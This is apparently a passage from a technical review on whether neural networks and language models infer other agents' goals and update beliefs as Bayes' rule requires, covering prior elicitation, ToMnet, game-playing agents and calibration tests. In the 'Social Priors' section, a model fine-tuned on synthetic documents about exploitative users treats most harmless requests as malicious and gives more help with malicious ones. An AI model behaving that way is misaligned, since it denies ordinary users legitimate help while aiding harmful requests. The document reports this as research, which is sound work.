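Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, accept most of these observations but reject the label "non-Bayesian". They call the two estimators the memorizing and the generalizing predictor, and treat training itself as a choice between them. The log odds in favour of memorizing are:

γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK

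N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is on the training tasks. ΔK is how much more complex the memorizing predictor is, which is estimated by compressing the code and data each predictor needs. A list of 30,000 tasks takes far more space than the formula for ridge regression. The constants α and γ, and a third that scales the complexity, are fitted to the network's behaviour. The forecast averages the two predictors, weighted by these odds.

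Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the network generalizes. As training continues, the memorized list's better fit can outweigh its complexity, so a network may learn to handle new tasks and later lose the ability. With more tasks, the list gets longer and its advantage in loss shrinks, so the switch to memorization takes disproportionately longer. The formula closely predicted the networks' outputs across many versions of three tasks: regression, classification and drawing balls from urns. In regression, it explained 97% of the variance on average. Wider networks memorized more, which the fitted model represents as a smaller penalty for complexity.

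The two groups disagree about what happens with very many tasks. Raventós and colleagues saw networks keep moving towards the general rule for as long as they trained them. In the urn task, Wurgaft and colleagues saw networks drift slowly back towards memorizing even with very many tasks, which would mean the threshold depends on how long the network is trained. Their theory does allow the return to memorizing to take infinitely long when the two predictors give nearly the same forecasts.

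Whether the networks count as Bayesian depends partly on the definition, since almost any behaviour is Bayesian under some prior. The formula is credible because it predicts when a network will switch. For inferring goals, the useful result is that training on enough different cases can give a network an effective prior wider than those cases. But the "new" tasks in these experiments came from the same normal distribution as the old ones. A network trained on thousands of office workers might infer an unfamiliar taste in drinks and still fail to infer the goal of someone who had come to inspect the wiring. It is also unknown whether ordinary text is diverse enough to pass such a threshold because, as Raventós and colleagues point out, it is unclear how to divide a text corpus into tasks and count them.

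### What a prompt can change

If the trained prior is wrong for the present case, a user can try to correct it with a prompt. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Li et al., 2025) analyses when this is possible for an ideal Bayesian predictor. The prompt is extra evidence, so it can only move the predictor to a posterior that some evidence would produce. If the target is a single task with nonzero prior probability, a long enough prompt will reach it. Prompting may fail if the target requires behaviour unlike anything in the training mixture, or if the target is a mixture of several tasks, even when training included them all.

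Researchers tested this with networks trained on coins whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. They first tried every possible prefix of six tosses to make the networks predict optimally for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, and none worked. Six tosses are too few, since one head and five tails bring the ideal forecast for heads only to 0.25. A "soft" prefix did work. It consists of tuned numerical vectors that correspond to no actual token, so it can put the network into states that no real sequence of six tosses would.

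The second target was an equal mixture of two coins, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 80%. No prefix of either kind succeeded, even a soft prefix of 25 vectors, but retraining the weights did. Prefixes failed because the trained prior was flat. With a flat prior, every sequence of tosses gives a posterior with a single peak, and the target has two. A prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails matches the mixture's average, but it makes the predictor confident that the coin is fair, when both coins in the mixture are biased.

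The same problem could arise if someone gave a predictor a balanced list of past tea and coffee choices to convey that each visitor to an office is devoted to one drink or the other. The predictor might conclude instead that each visitor is indifferent. With a language model, the prompt can also state the proportions in words. Genewein and colleagues prove that a predictor can reach any mixture if its training included sequences that begin with a description of the mixture and then follow it. Ordinary text contains something like this construction, although they consider it artificial.

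Typical prompts make a predictor more certain, but surprising ones can make it less certain. Suppose the prior gives 99% to a fair coin and 1% to a coin that always lands tails. After seven tails in a row, the posterior for the second coin is 56%, so a predictor that was nearly sure the coin was fair is now close to undecided. If the prior had given the second coin zero probability, its posterior would have stayed at zero after any number of tails.

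### Reading out a model's prior

For a commercial language model, nobody outside the company can count the training cases, so researchers try to recover the prior from the model's answers. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, adapted a method that psychologists use on people. They told GPT-4 a man's current age and asked how long he would live. If it answered 80, they drew a new age at random between 1 and 80 and asked again in a fresh prompt. They ran 100 of these chains, each with 12 rounds.

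The chain reveals the prior if each answer h is a random draw from the model's posterior given the data d. Suppose the answers at some round already follow the prior p(h). The data generated from them follow p(d), the overall distribution of the data, and the next answers follow:

Σ_d p(h | d) × p(d) = p(h)

So the prior stays the same from one step of a chain to the next, and under fairly mild conditions chains that start elsewhere drift towards it. GPT-4's answers about lifespans, cake baking times and film takings peaked in about the same places as people's answers in earlier experiments. Its answers were more accurate than people's for the reigns of pharaohs, which people overestimate. Its prior for coins seemed to put nearly all the probability on coins that always land heads or always land tails.

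That last result is suspicious because, as *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) showed, a model with no prior could produce it. If a model simply repeats the proportion it has just seen, seven heads in ten tosses gives an answer of 0.7. The next ten tosses, drawn with that probability, might give eight heads, and the chain wanders until it reaches zero or ten heads, where it stays. To distinguish copying from Bayesian inference, Cui and Yu varied the starting point, which shouldn't affect where a Bayesian's chain ends up. GPT-4o mini's coin results depended on the starting point, much as the copying rule predicts, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's centred on a fair coin regardless of it. The lifespan results converged for every model tested.

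The method also can't be used to test whether in-context learning is Bayesian, because it assumes that it is. A recovered prior is useful only to the extent that it predicts other answers from the same model.

### Priors about people

Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) applied the method to trustworthiness in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*. In the Trust Game, a sender gives part of $10 to a receiver, the experimenter triples that amount, and the receiver decides how much to return. The researchers gave twenty language models five past exchanges and had them predict the share that the next receiver would return. In experiments with people, the average share is 0.372, with a standard deviation of 0.114. GPT-4.1's prior came closest to these figures. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast predicted lower returns, and a few models had priors with two separate peaks, which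 would fit a population with two kinds of receiver.

The chains started from nine values between 0.1 and 0.9 and converged, which rules out simple copying. The width of these priors is less certain. The prompt asked for a prediction, so the model may have answered with the average of its posterior instead of a random draw from it. If so, the chain would have the right centre but too little spread, and a model with exactly the human prior would appear to have a standard deviation of about 0.078. As a check, Yan and colleagues used the recovered prior to predict GPT-4.1's decisions as a receiver. The correlation was 0.82, barely better than the 0.79 for a flat prior, though the typical error fell from 0.16 to 0.12.

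The prior also depended on how the prompt described the sender. Before either player had acted, GPT-4.1 predicted a return of about 0.45 from the other player when the prompt described the sender as warm and competent, and 0.18 when it described the sender as neither. Warmth affected the prediction far more than competence did.

Two models can also lean towards the same conclusion with very different confidence. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (Cheng, Griffiths and Snell, 2026) used questions about people that could not be answered from the accompanying text, and estimated how much probability small open models gave to the stereotyped answer, the opposite answer and "unknown". Gemma 3 4B had similar bias scores for disability and religion, but it mostly chose "unknown" on religion and usually chose one of the other two answers on disability.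 The paper treats these priors as summaries of behaviour and does not claim that the network stores them.

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) deliberately changed a model's prior about users' motives by training copies of Qwen3-32B on matched sets of about 12,000 synthetic documents on how people use AI assistants. The tasks were the same in each set, but the users' usual motive varied from helping others to exploiting them. The copy trained on documents about exploitative users attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, while no other copy exceeded 2%. Even when such documents made up only 1% of the training text, the model endorsed their description of users 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on web text alone.

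The suspicious copy's judgments also did not change with evidence about individuals. On requests that could serve good or bad ends, it attributed bad intent 99% of the time. An exploitative history raised that figure by 26 to 29 percentage points for the other copies, compared with a helpful history, but made no difference for the suspicious copy. The suspicious copy may have failed to update, but a strong prior would produce almost the same result. Suppose an ordinary observer puts the probability of bad intent at 0.10 after the helpful history and 0.37 after the exploitative one. With the same evidence, an observer with a much more suspicious prior could be at 0.95 and 0.99.

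Other results fit the Bayesian account less well. In a trust game, the copy trained on helpful users sent nothing to a partner with a record of three exploitative exchanges, but sent $4.30 to a partner with a record of ten. More evidence of exploitation should not have raised its trust. The suspicious copy also gave more help with malicious requests than the original model did. Suspicion of users can't explain this, so the documents had evidently changed more than the copy's beliefs about people.

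### Unusual people

A narrow prior can make an observer confident in a goal the person doesn't have. Suppose the stranger in the corridor wants neither drink and is pacing during a phone call, equally likely to turn left or right. In ten turns, she happens to go left six times. An observer who considers only tea and coffee, with the original prior and β = 1, gives coffee a probability of 0.96. Her turns fit coffee badly but tea worse, and the posterior compares only those two goals. If the observer had given pacing a prior probability of 1%, the posterior probability of pacing would be 0.25 after these ten turns and 0.78 after twenty in the same proportion.

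Allowing for many more goals would remedy this, but the observer would then need more steps to reach a conclusion. Suppose each step is 7.4 times as likely under the true goal as under any other, the same ratio by which a left turn favors coffee over tea. With two equally likely goals, one step raises the probability of the true goal to 0.88. With a hundred, the probability is only 0.07 after one step and 0.36 after two, and it takes four steps to pass 0.9. A model that has to reply to a user's first message doesn't have that much evidence, so it will mostly rely on which goals are common in its training data.

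A prior learned from training data is less accurate for people who differ from their group. For *PersonaMem-v2*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) simulated long conversations in which users revealed their preferences only in passing, for example in an email they wanted polished. They then tested whether OpenAI models, including versions of GPT-5, could choose or write replies that suited each user. The models were right only 37% to 48% of the time overall, and they did worse on preferences that went against the stereotype of the user's background. Jiang and colleagues attribute this gap to the models' reliance on population priors.

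A model that missed the relevant remark and guessed from the user's background would show the same gap without weighing any evidence. Repeating the evidence would help separate the two explanations. If a user's unusual preference came up in five conversations instead of one, a Bayesian observer's accuracy on it should rise towards its accuracy on ordinary preferences, at a rate that depends on how rare the observer had thought the preference was.

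## Networks trained to infer other agents from their behaviour

Researchers who train a small network on simulated agents instead of text can choose the whole population of agents, so they know the correct prior and can sometimes calculate the correct forecast. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) trained ToMnet this way to predict what an agent will do next from a record of its moves around a small grid.

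ToMnet consists of three networks trained together. The character network reads records of the agent's behaviour in earlier grids and condenses them into an embedding, a short list of numbers that describes the agent. The mental-state network reads what the agent has done so far in the current grid. The prediction network combines both outputs with the current state of the grid and gives a probability for each possible next action. In most experiments it also predicts which object the agent will take and which squares it will visit.

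The trained weights are the same for every agent, so they can encode only what is true of the population in general. Rabinowitz and colleagues compare the weights to a prior over agents and the embedding of one agent to a posterior. But the design does not require the embedding to be a probability distribution or the network to apply Bayes' rule, so any Bayesian behaviour has to come from training.

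### Agents with habits but no goals

The agents in the first experiment had no goals. Each moved up, down, left or right or stayed put with fixed probabilities, whatever the grid looked like. The researchers drew these probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how predictable the agents are. At α = 0.01, nearly every agent repeats one action almost all the time, while at α = 3 most agents mix all five.

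For each value of α, the team trained a separate ToMnet on 1,000 agents. The network saw between 0 and 10 past actions by an agent, each in a different grid, and predicted the agent's first action in a new one. If the agent has taken an action k times in n observations, Bayes' rule gives this forecast for it:

(k + α) / (n + 5α)

Before any observation, the Bayesian forecast gives each action a probability of 0.2. After one move left, the probability of another is 0.96 if α = 0.01 but only 0.25 if α = 3. After five moves left in a row, these probabilities rise to 0.99 and 0.40. ToMnet's forecasts closely tracked the exact Bayesian values for whichever population it had trained on. In a version whose embedding had only two numbers, an agent's embedding reflected how often the agent had taken each action, which is all an ideal observer needs to know here.

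Rabinowitz and colleagues also tested each network on agents from the other populations. The forecasts got worse, and the errors followed those of an ideal observer with the same mistaken prior. Suppose an observer expects α = 0.01 and sees an agent from the α = 3 population move left once. The observer gives the other four actions a combined probability of 0.04 instead of the correct 0.75, which adds 2.7 bits to the expected log loss on the next action. Expecting α = 3 when the agent comes from the α = 0.01 population adds 1.7 bits. The match between the network's errors and the ideal observer's is better evidence that the network had learned a prior than its accuracy on familiar agents, which many methods would predict well.

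A network trained on both populations together learned to infer both an agent's population and its individual habits, which statisticians call hierarchical inference. If the two populations are equally common, two moves left in a row raise the probability that the agent comes from the predictable population to 0.79, and the ideal forecast gives a third move left a probability of 0.84. If the agent moves left and then up, the probability that it comes from the predictable population is 0.05, and the ideal forecast gives a move left next a probability of 0.25.

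Rabinowitz and his co-authors were not surprised by these results, since the general theory of meta-learning predicts them. The experiment is still valuable because it compares a learned observer of agents with the exact answer. But the agents had no intentions, so the experiment can't show whether a network would infer them.

### Inferring what an agent wants

The next agents had goals. Each grid contained four objects, and each agent strongly preferred one. The agent lost 0.01 points for every move and 0.05 for walking into a wall, and it planned the best route for its own preferences. ToMnet was given one complete path and then predicted the agent's behaviour in a new grid, with the walls and objects in different places. Its predictions of the next move, the final object and the route resembled the agent's true behaviour.

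A second version saw only one move from each of up to ten earlier grids, and its predictions improved with each added move. Even with no earlier moves, it predicted sensible behaviour, such as moving away from a corner or taking the only object within reach. Its training did not require it to infer the agents' rewards, but its two-number embeddings separated the agents by preferred object, even when it was trained only to predict the next action.

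In a third version, a fifth of the agents lost 0.5 points per move, so they usually took the closest object. If an agent made a long trip to an orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would head for orange from anywhere in the next grid. If an agent took the nearest object, which was green, ToMnet mostly predicted that it would again take something nearby. A short trip to the green object is weak evidence of a preference for green, because an agent with a high penalty for moving would have done the same. ToMnet learned from examples to take the penalty for an action into account, whereas the builders of an inverse-planning model write this in by hand.

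The researchers then used agents that were neural networks they had trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network's behaviour to earn more reward. Some agents were blind, some could see but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. ToMnet's average log loss when predicting the next action of unfamiliar agents was 0.73. Swapping the character embeddings between agents raised the loss to 1.69, slightly worse than the 1.61 from giving all five actions equal probability.

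The network's predictions therefore depended on what it had inferred about the agent. This comes close to meeting the second standard for implementing Bayesian inference, which requires that changing an internal posterior changes the output in the right way. But the swap was crude because it replaced all of the network's inferences about an agent at once. Nobody checked whether moving the embedding part of the way from one goal to another would change the forecast by the amount Bayes' rule requires.

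### Agents with false beliefs

A common test of theory of mind is the Sally-Anne test, in which Sally leaves an object somewhere and Anne moves it while Sally is away. A child who understands false beliefs predicts that Sally will look where she left it. In the grid version, the agent could see only a five-by-five window around itself. It passed its preferred object on the way to a marked square, which it had to reach before collecting the object. When it reached the square, the objects sometimes swapped places.

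If the swap happened out of view, the agent was still just as likely to turn back towards the old location. ToMnet's input included the whole grid, so it had to distinguish where the object was from where the agent had last seen it. It correctly predicted that distant swaps would affect the agent's next move much less than nearby ones, though it somewhat overestimated the effect of distant swaps.

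The results were much the same when the training data contained no swaps. This is impressive generalisation, but it also suggests that ToMnet may simply have learned that an agent's next move depends on the squares near it and the things it has already passed. That rule gives the right predictions here without representing the agent's belief about where the object is.

To obtain the agents' beliefs directly, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the agents to report where they thought each object was. They then trained ToMnet to predict these reports, and it learned to do so from the agents' behaviour alone. The researchers doubt that the method would scale, because it requires access to other agents' beliefs during training and because nobody can predict another agent's beliefs about every aspect of the world.

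### A policy or an intention

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. An intention is a goal that explains why someone follows a particular policy. As in the corridor example, an observer who has inferred a coffee drinker's goal can use a map to predict what she will do in an unfamiliar building. Knowing only what she does in the old building is not enough to make that prediction.

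The random agents in the first ToMnet experiment had policies but no intentions, so Bayesian inference about an agent does not always involve inferring what it wants. In the experiment with four objects, the network came closer to inferring an intention, because the objects' positions changed from grid to grid and a habit such as "tends to go left" would have predicted the agent's behaviour badly. But the new grids came from the same generator as the training grids. Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, criticise this kind of evaluation because it is hard to tell from it how abstract a network's understanding is.

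Their benchmark separates goals from habits with tests adapted from research on infants. An agent goes eight times to the same object, which is always in roughly the same place. Then the object trades places with a second one. An observer who has inferred a goal expects the agent to follow the object, and one who has inferred a habit expects it to return to the old place. In the original experiment, infants of five and nine months looked longer when a hand reached to the familiar side for a different toy, which suggests they had expected the hand to follow the first toy.

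The deep-learning models that Gandhi and colleagues tested did not reason as infants do. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) later presented an explicit Bayesian model that succeeded on the benchmark.

Engineers can also build the goal into a network's output. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) describes a network that gives a planner samples from a posterior over an opponent's objective, generating 1,000 in about seven milliseconds. In *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025), a network's posterior narrows on the true goal as it sees more of a demonstration. Both systems show that a network can amortise inference about goals. They can't show that a network trained only on prediction would learn to infer goals by itself, because their designers chose the goal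 as the hidden variable.

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) instead puts the posterior over short computer programs that describe what a person does. These programs can capture routines without referring to a goal.

### Recognising an opponent

An agent in a game has to act on what it infers, and its opponent may respond. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google, 2026) studies this using the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each of 100 rounds, both players choose to cooperate or defect. A player who cooperates loses one point and gives the opponent two, so each player gains one point if both cooperate and nothing if both defect.

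The researchers trained small recurrent networks to play a repeated game. Each network played half of its episodes against another learning network and half against a fixed strategy. The fixed strategy was defined by five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The network received no label identifying its opponent, so it had to work out which kind it faced from the opponent's moves.

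Inferring the opponent's strategy is useful because the best move depends on it. Defecting always earns one point more per round against an opponent who cooperates at random, but against one who copies the network's last move, it gains a point now and loses two in the next round. An ideal observer who knows that the strategy is fixed can treat each of the five probabilities as the bias of an unknown coin, so the best forecast needs only a count of the opponent's moves after each outcome.

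Weis and colleagues found that networks trained only against fixed strategies learned to approach the best response to a new opponent within an episode. They measured the networks' rewards and moves but did not compare the networks' forecasts with those of an ideal observer. The results are therefore good evidence that the networks adapt to an opponent's policy, but weaker evidence that they do so by Bayesian inference. The results also don't show that the networks can infer intentions, because the fixed opponents had no intentions.

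When the networks trained on the full mixture of opponents, they learned to cooperate with one another, whereas networks that learn independently in this game often end up defecting. They cooperated under both a standard reinforcement-learning method and a new one, in which a network learns to predict the whole game and chooses moves by simulating 15 rounds ahead. Weis and colleagues traced the cooperation to a weakness in agents that adapt.

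### How an adaptive player can be extorted

Suppose a player cooperates 80% of the time after her opponent cooperates and never after he defects. Over a long game, she will cooperate 0.8 times as often as he does, regardless of his strategy. If he cooperates in a share y of the rounds, his average score is 2 × 0.8y − y = 0.6y and hers is 2y − 0.8y = 1.2y, so her score is always twice his. He scores the most by cooperating every time, which earns him 0.6 points a round and her 1.2. If both always cooperated, each would earn 1 point a round.

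*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that strategies of this kind, called extortionate, exist. They work on an opponent who correctly infers the policy and responds in their own best interest. If the opponent ignored the evidence and always defected, both players would score zero.

Press and Dyson argue that only a player with a theory of mind about the opponent can do better. If he infers only her policy, he treats the 80% as fixed and accepts the terms. If he also infers her intention, which is to earn points, and that she would change her policy to do so, he can refuse to cooperate until she offers a fairer split. Refusing makes sense only if she might change her policy. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016) reports laboratory experiments in which people played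 long games against opponents they knew were programs. Extortionate programs earned more than generous ones, and over half of them averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given.

Weis and colleagues looked for the same weakness in their networks. They froze a network that had learned to adapt to fixed strategies and trained a new one against it. The new network learned to extort the frozen one, earning about 0.9 points a round with the predictive method and 1.25 with the standard method. Both figures are well above the zero points earned under mutual defection, which explains why training moves networks away from defecting.

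They then trained two extorting networks against each other. The networks adapted to each other and cooperated more as each episode went on, whereas two players that rigidly followed the 80% rule would soon stop cooperating, since each would cooperate less often than the other had. Against an opponent that reciprocates cooperation 80% of the time, withholding it once saves one point but loses an expected 1.6 in the next round. Each network could therefore score higher by cooperating more, which gave the other an incentive to do the same. Weight updates then reinforced this cooperation. With the standard method, some runs later collapsed into mutual defection.

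Two further experiments removed parts of the set-up. In one, the network was told at the start either a fixed opponent's five probabilities or that the opponent was another learner, so it no longer had to adapt during the episode to respond well. A network that doesn't adapt can't be extorted, so an opponent gains nothing by making cooperation conditional and does best by defecting. In the other, networks played only one another, so they had no variety of opponents to learn to identify. Both experiments ended in mutual defection. For the predictive method, the second result is slightly harder to attribute to the lack of variety, because the researchers also replaced the method's initial training games with random moves.

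### Unfamiliar partners

Cooperative games test a different use of the same inference. In the video game Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen and earn points by delivering soup, and a good partner adapts to how the other cook works. Coordination Transformers (CooT), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, learn to do this in context. Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *CooT*, created partners with hidden rewards, such as a cook who loses points for picking up dishes. For each partner, they trained a second agent to respond as well as possible to that partner. A transformer then learned to predict the second agent's actions from a record of up to five earlier games with the same partner.

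Across five kitchens, CooT averaged 69 points with unfamiliar partners, compared with 56 for the best of the main rival methods. It had no clear advantage in kitchens where the cooks could work separately, but it had a large one in a kitchen with several recipes, where it scored 46 and the best rival scored 30. It improved over about the first 15 games with a partner. When the experimenters suddenly replaced the partner, CooT took one to six games to recover. In a study with 36 people, half chose it as the best of four partners, although its average rating for adaptability was only slightly higher than the next best (3.1 against 2.9).

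CooT is trained on the best response to its partner, never on the partner's goal, so its training doesn't reward distinguishing between partners who want different things but call for the same response. It also did worse when the researchers gave it more than five past games, whereas an ideal observer can't expect to do worse with more evidence. Wang and colleagues suggest that the older games were out of date because CooT had since changed its own play. An ideal observer would allow for that, so CooT was at best approximating one.

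Networks also tend to learn only what they can use. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies et al., 2025) trained recurrent networks purely to earn points in Overcooked, with partners that differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and serve soup. It then used probes to look for the partner's speeds in the networks' memory. The probes were most accurate for networks that had met many partners and could decide which job the partner did, and much less accurate for networks that had no control over the partner's job. The partners differed in ability but not in goals, so the networks did not have to infer goals.

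The strongest evidence against robust adaptation comes from Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*. They used a harder version of Overcooked, in which each cook sees only part of the kitchen. The training partners were 80 agents produced by reinforcement learning, and the test partners followed hand-written rules. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer, on which CooT is based, scored 7.4 in familiar kitchens with new partners, the same as an agent acting at random. Another method, trained on records of agents gradually improving, scored 8.1. Scores didn't rise as the games went on, and neither larger networks nor information about the partner's actions reliably helped.

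Jing and colleagues conclude that the networks failed to perform the Bayesian inference needed to identify the partner. The networks' scores only partly support this. In four of the six familiar kitchens, the two methods had identical averages. Both earned 40 points with the most capable partners, who could do the job alone, and nothing with the two least capable kinds, so those kitchens could hardly have revealed whether a network adapted to its partner. Even in the other two kitchens, a network might have identified the partner but not known how to respond.

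Even an ideal observer might have failed if its prior covered only the training partners. But Jing et al. also tested the networks with unfamiliar partners of the same kind as those in training and report that the failures persisted, so a bad prior probably isn't the whole explanation. Settling this would require comparing the networks' forecasts of the partner's actions with those of an ideal observer trained on the same partners.

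### From simulated agents to text

Weis and colleagues suggest that their results could extend to large language models, which already learn in context and are trained on varied data. But their training rewarded networks for identifying the opponent in every episode, while training on ordinary text rewards this only when it helps predict the next word. Their experiment with labelled opponents also suggests that a model might not cooperate if a prompt told it exactly whom it was facing.

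Text also differs from ToMnet's training data in what it records. ToMnet was trained on everything its agents did in many randomly generated grids, with no explanation of why they did it. A novelist or journalist reports only the actions that seem to matter and often gives the motive too. If a novelist writes that a woman is thirsty and then describes her walking down a corridor, a language model can predict that she will buy a drink without inferring anything from her route. Such stories could teach a model a lot about how goals lead to actions, which is the likelihood in Bayes' rule, but they give it less practice at inferring an unstated goal from actions.

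The failures don't directly show how language models would perform either. The networks that Jing and colleagues tested had learned about cooking only from their training games. A language model has been trained on text about cooks who hate washing up, and might recognise one from very little evidence.

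## Whether general-purpose language models update as Bayes' rule requires

To infer that a cook hates washing up, a model needs some knowledge of cooks and must revise its belief by the right amount as dirty plates pile up. Researchers usually test this skill at revising beliefs on coins, quiz questions or invented proteins instead of people, because the right answer is easier to calculate. Most of the tests need only a model's forecasts or stated probabilities, so many also work on commercial models whose weights are secret.

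### Checks that need only a model's answers

Some evidence is exchangeable, meaning its order carries no information. Suppose the stranger in the corridor passes three identical junctions, and the observer is certain that she wants the same drink throughout. With the original prior and β = 1, left-left-right and right-left-left must both give a posterior of 0.76 for coffee. Conversely, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) point out in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* that, by a theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti, a forecaster who is indifferent to order in sequences of any length forecasts, under mild conditions, exactly as a Bayesian with some prior would.

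Human behaviour is often not exchangeable. If the stranger might change her mind, her latest turn is better evidence of what she wants now than her first, so a Bayesian observer would take the order into account. An order effect therefore counts against a model only when the order is irrelevant.

The martingale check, which the bandit-playing transformers mostly failed, compares the present forecast with the weighted average of the forecasts that might follow it. After one left turn, the ideal forecast of another is 0.70. It rises to 0.85 if the stranger turns left again and falls to 0.35 if she turns right, so the weighted average is 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.35 = 0.70. If a model's forecast rose to 0.95 after the second left turn instead, the average would be 0.77, and the model could raise its forecast just by simulating her next turn. Falck and his co-authors call this an "introspective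 hallucination".

Passing the check proves less than failing it, because a forecaster that isn't Bayesian can pass. For example, a forecaster that always moves halfway towards the latest event would also go from 0.70 to either 0.85 or 0.35. But its forecast is 0.425 after a left and then a right, and 0.675 after a right and then a left, whereas the Bayesian observer is back at 0.70 in both cases.

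Stated probabilities are coherent if they obey the basic rules of probability. If they don't, a bookmaker can construct a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to whoever stated the probabilities but together lose them money whatever happens. For example, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro how likely China was to blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026, and it gave a probability of 35%. In a separate chat, it gave a probability of 88% that China would not. Someone betting on these probabilities would consider $0.35 a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if China does, and $0.88 a fair price for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Buying both tickets would cost $1.23 and return $1 either way.

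Researchers can also measure how far a model's posterior is from the exact one, usually by KL divergence. Computing the exact posterior requires a prior and a likelihood. The comparison shows whether the model gets the right answer if the experimenter supplies both, but only whether the model's conclusions follow from its own assumptions if the model supplies them.

### Early results with coins

Falck and colleagues ran the martingale check on models from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4, all since superseded. In the main coin experiment, each model saw 50 tosses and then continued the sequence many times. Across 25 further tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, but GPT-4 was the main exception. Across 100 further tosses, the models left that range more often. On numbers drawn from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and GPT-3.5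 deviated in other versions of it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on invented patient records written in words. The researchers concluded that their results falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

The failures on long sequences are the weakest part of this evidence, as Falck and his colleagues recognise. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100, so almost any approximate reasoner would fail eventually. They also suggest that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the largest GPT-3 on the coin task because of their extra training to follow instructions, which rewards things other than matching a distribution.

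*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) ran the same check on ordinary multiple-choice questions. A model answered the same question repeatedly with its previous answers in its context, and its forecasts drifted in the early rounds even though it had received no new information.

A violation of the martingale property doesn't show whether the prior or the updating is at fault. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tried to separate the two. They asked small open models to complete sentences such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and found that every model favoured heads. Models without instruction training gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% whatever bias the prompt stated, and instruction-trained models followed the stated bias only slightly better. Example tosses from the biased coin helped much more than descriptions of it. Three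 tosses improved the forecasts considerably, though even 100 did not bring them all the way to the true bias.

Gupta and his co-authors attribute most of the error to poor priors and consider the updating broadly Bayesian, but their results make the updating look worse than that. They showed the models 100 tosses from a coin whose chance of heads dropped from 75% to 25% halfway through. They fitted a Bayesian formula in which the weight of each past toss is multiplied by a factor γ with every new toss. A γ of 1 would mean that past tosses lose no weight. The best-fitting γ was 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.47 for its instruction-trained version, and the lowest for any model was 0.31.

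After many tosses, the latest toss has a weight of 1 − γ in the forecast. That weight is 12% for the first Llama model and 53% for the second, whereas an ideal observer of an unchanging coin would give the fiftieth toss about 2%. Some forgetting is sensible when a coin can change, but one change in 100 tosses hardly justifies giving the latest toss more weight than all the others combined, as the second model does. An observer who weighted people's actions this way would mostly predict that they will repeat whatever they just did.

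Larger models did not do better in this experiment, which included a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. However, *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models updated more consistently with Bayes' rule on statements in ordinary language.

### What an order effect costs

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models fail the exact tests and ask how much the failures matter for prediction. They measure this by the extra log loss compared with an ideal Bayesian forecaster. They prove that the average extra loss from reading evidence in one arbitrary order equals the loss that would remain if the model averaged its forecasts over all orders, plus a penalty for not averaging.

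Suppose the correct forecast is 0.7, and a model outputs 0.6 when the evidence comes in one order and 0.8 when it comes in the other. The two forecasts average 0.7, so the whole loss comes from the order effect, and it is only 0.036 bits per prediction.

The losses for real models were this size or smaller. After 256 coin tosses, the extra loss was 0.020 bits for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.011 bits for the 14B version. With four possible symbols instead of two, it was 0.039 and 0.022 bits. The researchers had mixed 1% uniform guessing into these forecasts to rule out infinite losses. But log loss is a lenient measure. In the two-coin example, a forecaster that assumed the more likely coin lost 0.005 bits, less than either Qwen model. And a swing from 0.6 to 0.8 could easily change the decision of someone who acts on the forecast.

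A model could also score well after 256 tosses by reporting the share of heads so far, because by then that share almost equals the Bayesian forecast. The two differ more when there is little evidence. After a single symbol, a forecaster that relies on past frequencies gives every unseen symbol a probability of zero, while a Bayesian gives each some probability. In the test with four symbols, the Qwen models also gave unseen symbols some probability. Chlon and colleagues found a similar difference in linear regression, where in 85% to 99% of cases the forecasts were closer to the full Bayesian prediction than to one based on a single best estimate. This bears on the dispute with the gradient-descent account because it suggests that the models' forecasts partly reflect uncertainty about the slope.

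The researchers traced much of the order effect to positional encoding, the signal that marks each token's place in a transformer's input sequence. When they restarted the position numbers at each example, the variation between orders fell by a factor of about 21 and loss rose slightly. Small transformers trained without positional encoding showed no order effect. But position is essential when order carries information, and restarting the numbers badly damaged performance on a task in which the first example determined the answer.

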